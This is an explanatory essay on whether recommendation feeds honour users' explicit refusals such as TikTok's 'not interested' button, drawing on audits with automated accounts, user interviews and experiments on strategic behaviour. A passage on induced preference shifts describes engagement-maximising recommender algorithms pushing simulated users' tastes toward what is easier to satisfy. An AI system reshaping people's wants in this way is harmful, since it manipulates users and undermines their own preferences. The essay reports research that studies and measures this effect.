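In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the button on TikTok's live mobile app, using software to operate the app as a person would. They did five runs for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), with six new accounts per run, or 90 accounts in total.

Each run began with an account signalling an interest in a topic to TikTok. The account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed. It watched every video on the topic to the end and skipped the rest within two seconds. A language model classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions, hashtags and similar information.

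The researchers then copied this account's feed history to four new accounts by replaying the recorded data to TikTok's servers. Because the copies started with the same history, comparing them could show the effect of what each did next. For another 200 videos, two copies skipped everything, while the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "not interested". For 200 more videos after that, one account from each pair continued as before and the other went back to watching the topic.

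| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed after showing interest | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share of feed without showing interest | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which the button beat skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after using the button | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

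In the five runs where the button didn't beat skipping, the difference between them wasn't statistically significant.

A smaller test on cooking alone measured how much each action helped. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it and 4.75% for copies that used the button. Skipping therefore cut the unwanted videos by about 48%, while the button cut them by about 84% and brought the feed close to that of an account with no known interests.

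The accounts that used the button had watched each video before refusing it, so TikTok gave the refusal more weight than the viewing. This is good evidence that the button has an effect. The study's design may understate that effect for people who press it straight away.

Kaplan and colleagues counted a topic as having returned if an account that resumed watching it saw significantly more of it than the account that kept refusing it. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes once a user stops pressing the button. But the accounts in the experiment also watched every video on the topic that TikTok showed them after they stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether a refusal loses its effect by itself, or whether watching one or two videos is enough to undo it.

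The low rate at which betting videos returned may also be misleading. The feed of an account with no known interests contained only about three betting videos in 200, so an account that had successfully refused them would see few even if its feed went back to that level.

Whether TikTok should bring back a topic after someone presses "not interested" depends on why they are watching it again. A person who was tired of cooking videos in March may enjoy them in June and want TikTok to recommend them again. Someone trying to give up gambling may watch a few betting videos in a weak moment, leaving a viewing record that could look identical, but still want TikTok to keep those videos out of their feed.

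### What bots cannot show about people

The videos were unwanted only in the sense that the researchers had programmed the automated accounts to refuse them. The accounts also refused more consistently than most people could, and they never followed anyone, liked anything or developed a new interest to replace the old one. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't dismiss users who say the button did nothing for them. A statistically clear drop can still be much smaller than people expect after pressing the button.

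Many people may not know that they can refuse a recommendation. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* reports a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% of whom didn't know that the site's "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. In the paper's tests with automated accounts, the button removed an average of 88% of the unwanted recommendations from YouTube's homepage but had little effect on those next to a video.

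An earlier test with real people found much weaker effects. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran a randomised experiment with volunteers who had installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's group. Compared with sending nothing, "Not interested" prevented only 11% of recommendations similar to the rejected video, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Lodewick (2022) reported in *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want* that likes and dislikes also made very little difference.

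The figures of 88% and 11% come from different measures. The automated accounts repeatedly rejected one topic, and the researchers counted how much of it remained on the homepage. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them while using YouTube as usual. Most people's experience is probably closer to that of the volunteers, although people who install an extension to report bad recommendations are not typical users either.

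A button can also be designed to do nothing. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) describes a New York lawsuit alleging that TikTok gave some children and teenagers safety features that didn't work, during experiments that measured engagement and advertising revenue. TikTok disputes this. Some of Mozilla's volunteers also had a button that sent nothing, but they had signed up for a study.

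### A few statements against a lot of behaviour

A refusal that doesn't last is only one way inference could weaken people's stated preferences. People might start to believe what a system infers about them, or change their behaviour to influence those inferences. The system might also gradually change what they want.

A system can weight each stated refusal heavily and behaviour can still outweigh it, because the system records so much more behaviour. Suppose an app adds 1 to a topic's score whenever a user finishes a video and subtracts 10 whenever she taps "not interested". She taps it on two cooking videos, then finishes 25 others over the next month, some because she was too tired to scroll. Cooking's score is now +5, so the app shows her more of it. TikTok doesn't publish its weights, and its real model is certainly more complicated, but any system that simply adds up signals will have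 this problem.

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 people, most of whom used Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) or Xiaohongshu, an app for sharing posts and videos. One woman found that after she finished a long video, she had to mark related posts "not interested" several times to counteract having watched it. Another said that the button removed closely related posts but not loosely related ones, so she used it less.

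Her reaction suggests that the problem could reinforce itself. If people stop using the button because it seems to do little, the system gets fewer explicit refusals and relies even more on behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues showed on the live app that later viewing can override a refusal, at least for automated accounts. The idea that this discourages people from refusing is still a guess based on a few interviews.

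### Believing the guess

People partly learn what they are like from how others treat them, and a recommendation can work in the same way. In *An Audience of One* (2016), Summers, Smith and Reczek tested this with targeted advertisements. When participants believed that an advertiser had chosen an ad because of their browsing, they treated it as a label describing them. An ad for an environmentally friendly product, for example, could make them see themselves as greener, which made them more interested in buying it. The label had to fit something they had actually done.

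Seeing a predicted rating can change the rating a person gives. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed people ratings that a system had supposedly predicted for them, then asked for their own ratings of television shows and jokes. The researchers had made some of the predictions artificially high or low. People's ratings moved towards the predictions they saw, and larger distortions generally moved them further.

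Showing users a predicted rating also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a woman would have given a show three stars, but she sees the app's prediction of five and gives it four. The app's error is now one star instead of two, although its prediction was no better. If the developers then train the app on her rating, it will learn part of its own error as if it were her taste.

These experiments provide good evidence for the mechanism but not for how much it matters in daily life. The researchers measured people's reactions soon after a single message, and someone may give a show an extra star without enjoying it any more. The experiments also depended on people seeing the inference. A video feed usually doesn't show viewers its inferences, and a viewer who gets another baking video may not take it as a comment on her character.

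The effect is more likely with chatbots, because they describe users in words. A chatbot that says "since you prefer quiet holidays" lets the user correct the guess, but she may instead accept it as a description of herself because it sounds about right.

### Performing for the algorithm

People who know that an app tracks their behaviour can also skip posts or run searches in order to influence their feed, which Li and colleagues call "intentional implicit feedback". Of the 34 people they interviewed, 21 said they marked posts "not interested", 20 said they deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, and 19 said they ran searches to change what the app showed them. One talked loudly about topics in the hope that the app was listening.

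People used a button or setting in 10 of 12 reported attempts to get rid of inappropriate content, but relied on behaviour in 24 of 29 attempts to make a feed more varied. Some people also avoided the button out of consideration for others. One woman swiped past posts instead because she believed that if many users marked a post "not interested", it might not reach people who needed it. A platform that counts only explicit refusals will therefore miss many objections.

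Thirty-four interviews, mostly with people aged 18 to 25, can't show how common this is. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested it in an experiment with a music player. They analysed data from 657 people, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the software would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no such information. The software actually picked all the songs at random, so the quality of the recommendations couldn't explain any difference in behaviour.

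People who were told that likes and dislikes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. The researchers also told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This half rated 3.6 more songs on average and skipped three more within the first five seconds.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than people who were told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes or dislikes. This is a fair point, and it suggests that people already expected likes to count. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid getting too much of them.

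Average listening time didn't change significantly among people who were told that it mattered. But listeners trying to influence their recommendations would stay longer with songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, which might not change the average. Listening times did vary somewhat more in this group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Dwell time may therefore be less prone to strategic behaviour than likes, or five minutes may have been too short to reveal it.

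When someone acts to influence an algorithm, her behaviour is no longer a passive signal, but the system cannot detect this. Suppose a woman enjoys cat videos but skips them because she expects one view to fill her feed with cats. The app treats her skips as evidence that she dislikes them. This works well for both of them for now, because she gets the mixed feed she wanted. But if engineers introduce a new algorithm that always keeps the feed varied, it will leave out cats based on the old data, even though she would now happily watch a few.

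Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, analyse this problem as a repeated game between a platform and a user who knows how the algorithm works. They show that strategic behaviour can help the platform while its algorithm stays the same, if the two sides want similar things. But it also makes data collected under one algorithm an unreliable guide to how people would behave under another. A platform can even do worse by considering a wider range of user models, which would normally improve its predictions.

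A platform whose users like posts strategically might respond by switching to a signal they don't know about, such as scrolling speed. Once users find out, they may start to scroll strategically too, and they will trust the platform less. Cen and colleagues instead recommend algorithms that give users no reason to behave strategically and guarantee them a minimum benefit. They suggest offering a choice of algorithms and ways to give feedback. A "not interested" button that reliably worked would be one way to give feedback, because users could ask for fewer cat videos instead of pretending to be bored by them.

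### Wants that are easier to satisfy

A system can also improve its results by changing the person instead of its predictions. Suppose someone splits her viewing evenly between documentaries and celebrity gossip. She likes 80% of the gossip an app picks for her but only 50% of the documentaries, so the app succeeds with 65% of its choices overall. If she gradually lost interest in documentaries and watched only gossip, its success rate would rise to 80% without the app getting any better at choosing. Software that learns by trial and error to maximise long-term engagement could end up encouraging that shift without anyone intending it.

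Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied simulated users whose preferences depended partly on what they saw. An algorithm trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed the users' preferences towards a single point. An algorithm that considered only the next choice did the same, but less strongly.

To judge such changes, the researchers compared them with what they call natural shifts, meaning how preferences would have developed if the user had received random recommendations. Let *x* stand for an item the user chose, *u* for her preferences after using the real system and *u*′ for the preferences she would have had after the natural shift. The value of the item to her is the product of *x* and her preferences, so the measure adds up, over all the items:

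*x* · *u* − *x* · *u*′

If she values a clip at 8 but would have valued it at only 5 after the natural shift, the difference is 3. A high total means she likes what she gets largely because the system changed her. On a score based on this measure, the long-term algorithm was 35% worse than the short-term one, which was itself 40% worse than an algorithm the researchers trained to avoid such shifts.

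The measure can't distinguish manipulation from education. If a recommendation system introduced someone to jazz and she came to love it, her score would be high too. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method may flag harmless changes, and they treat a large shift as a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm. Random recommendations are also an odd standard for what is natural, because nobody's taste develops that way.

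None of this shows that real systems push people towards predictable wants. The researchers said when they published the paper that nobody had measured how often undesirable shifts happen in practice. The seven-week experiment found that X's algorithm changed people's political opinions, which makes an effect on other preferences plausible. But the experiment didn't test whether the new opinions were easier for X to serve.

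If using a recommendation system does change what people want, a survey taken afterwards won't reveal it, and people whose wants have shifted will have no reason to press "not interested". The platform would see fewer refusals and count this as an improvement. To detect the change, researchers would need to record what people want before they start using a system and compare them with similar people who use a different one.

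### Questions and guesses also shape answers

One reply to these worries is that stated preferences have always depended on how people are asked. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If choosing and pricing give opposite answers, people may have no settled preference for inference to erode.

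This is a good argument against treating every answer as beyond question, but it doesn't make behaviour a better guide, because what people watch depends on what the feed offers, just as what they say depends on the question. The argument also applies less to refusals than to ratings. Someone's rating of a video may change with the wording of the scale, but a person who asks an app to stop showing betting videos is making a request, and the company can honour it without deciding how deeply the person holds the preference.

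Another reply is that a good guess can help people say what they want. Someone may feel that her feed has become unpleasant without knowing why. If the app suggested that she tends to leave videos with shouting in them, she might recognise the problem and ask for fewer of them. A chatbot could help in the same way by pointing out a pattern in someone's past holidays.

When people agree with a guess about what they want, it is hard to tell whether they recognise an existing preference or are accepting a suggestion, since Summers and colleagues' participants also accepted descriptions that seemed to fit. Researchers could test this by showing some people a guess based on their own behaviour and others a guess based on a stranger's. If both groups agreed equally often, people would be learning little about themselves from the guesses. Asking again a few weeks later, without repeating the guess,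 would show whether the preference had lasted. The answer may well differ between a dislike of shouting, which a user can check against the next few videos, and a vague trait such as being adventurous.

### Designs in which a refusal binds

A system can avoid weighing statements against behaviour by using them for different purposes. *Continuous Behavioral Synthesis for Adaptive Health Dashboards* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a web page that shows measurements such as steps, sleep and heart rate, and rearranges itself for each user. Every panel has a like and a dislike button. Users can also drag panels around, and the software records when the mouse rests on a panel for more than half a second. A language model then uses all of this to write a new layout.

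The model has different instructions for each signal. It must remove anything the user has disliked, and it should keep panels the user has dragged to the top near the top. If the mouse has rested on a panel for a long time, the model should make that panel larger or more detailed. Santilli and colleagues treat such a pause only as a hint, and it cannot bring back a panel the user has rejected, however long it lasts.

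Six people tried the dashboard. One was a competitive athlete who disliked the panel showing her VO2 max, a measure of aerobic fitness. The new layout left it out, although any guess based on her profile would have put it near the top. When another user rejected her daily step count panel, the software removed it but kept a chart of her weekly steps in first place. This may be what she wanted, since she had said she preferred charts. But even a binding refusal needs interpretation, because the system has to decide whether she objected to the panel or to the subject.

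Six users are too few to show that people are better off with this design, and the researchers didn't test whether they were. The rule also exists only as text in the language model's instructions, and no other part of the program checks that the model follows it. A few lines of code that delete rejected panels from each new layout would enforce the refusal.

Refusals are easier to enforce on a dashboard, where every panel has a name, than in a video feed, where software first has to recognise the topic. The language model that Kaplan and colleagues used missed about a fifth of the cooking videos when tested against human judges. A filter with the same weakness would let those videos through even if TikTok treated every refusal as final. TikTok also offers keyword filters, which show more clearly what the user has refused but miss videos that don't use the keyword.

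People may regret a refusal that is too broad. Three of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had switched off personalisation altogether, but eventually switched it back on because the feed had become much less relevant. Their experience is a reason to offer narrower refusals, such as blocking a single topic, alongside the feed without profiling that European law requires large platforms to provide.

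Users also need a way to end a binding refusal, or a button pressed in irritation could hide a subject for years. The app could let people see and cancel their refusals, and when someone watched several videos on a refused topic, it could ask whether she wanted the topic back. The refusal would stand until she said yes. If she had refused cooking videos, she would miss only a few recipes while the app waited for her answer, and she could still search for them, but lifting a refusal of betting videos without asking could help restart a habit she had been trying to break.
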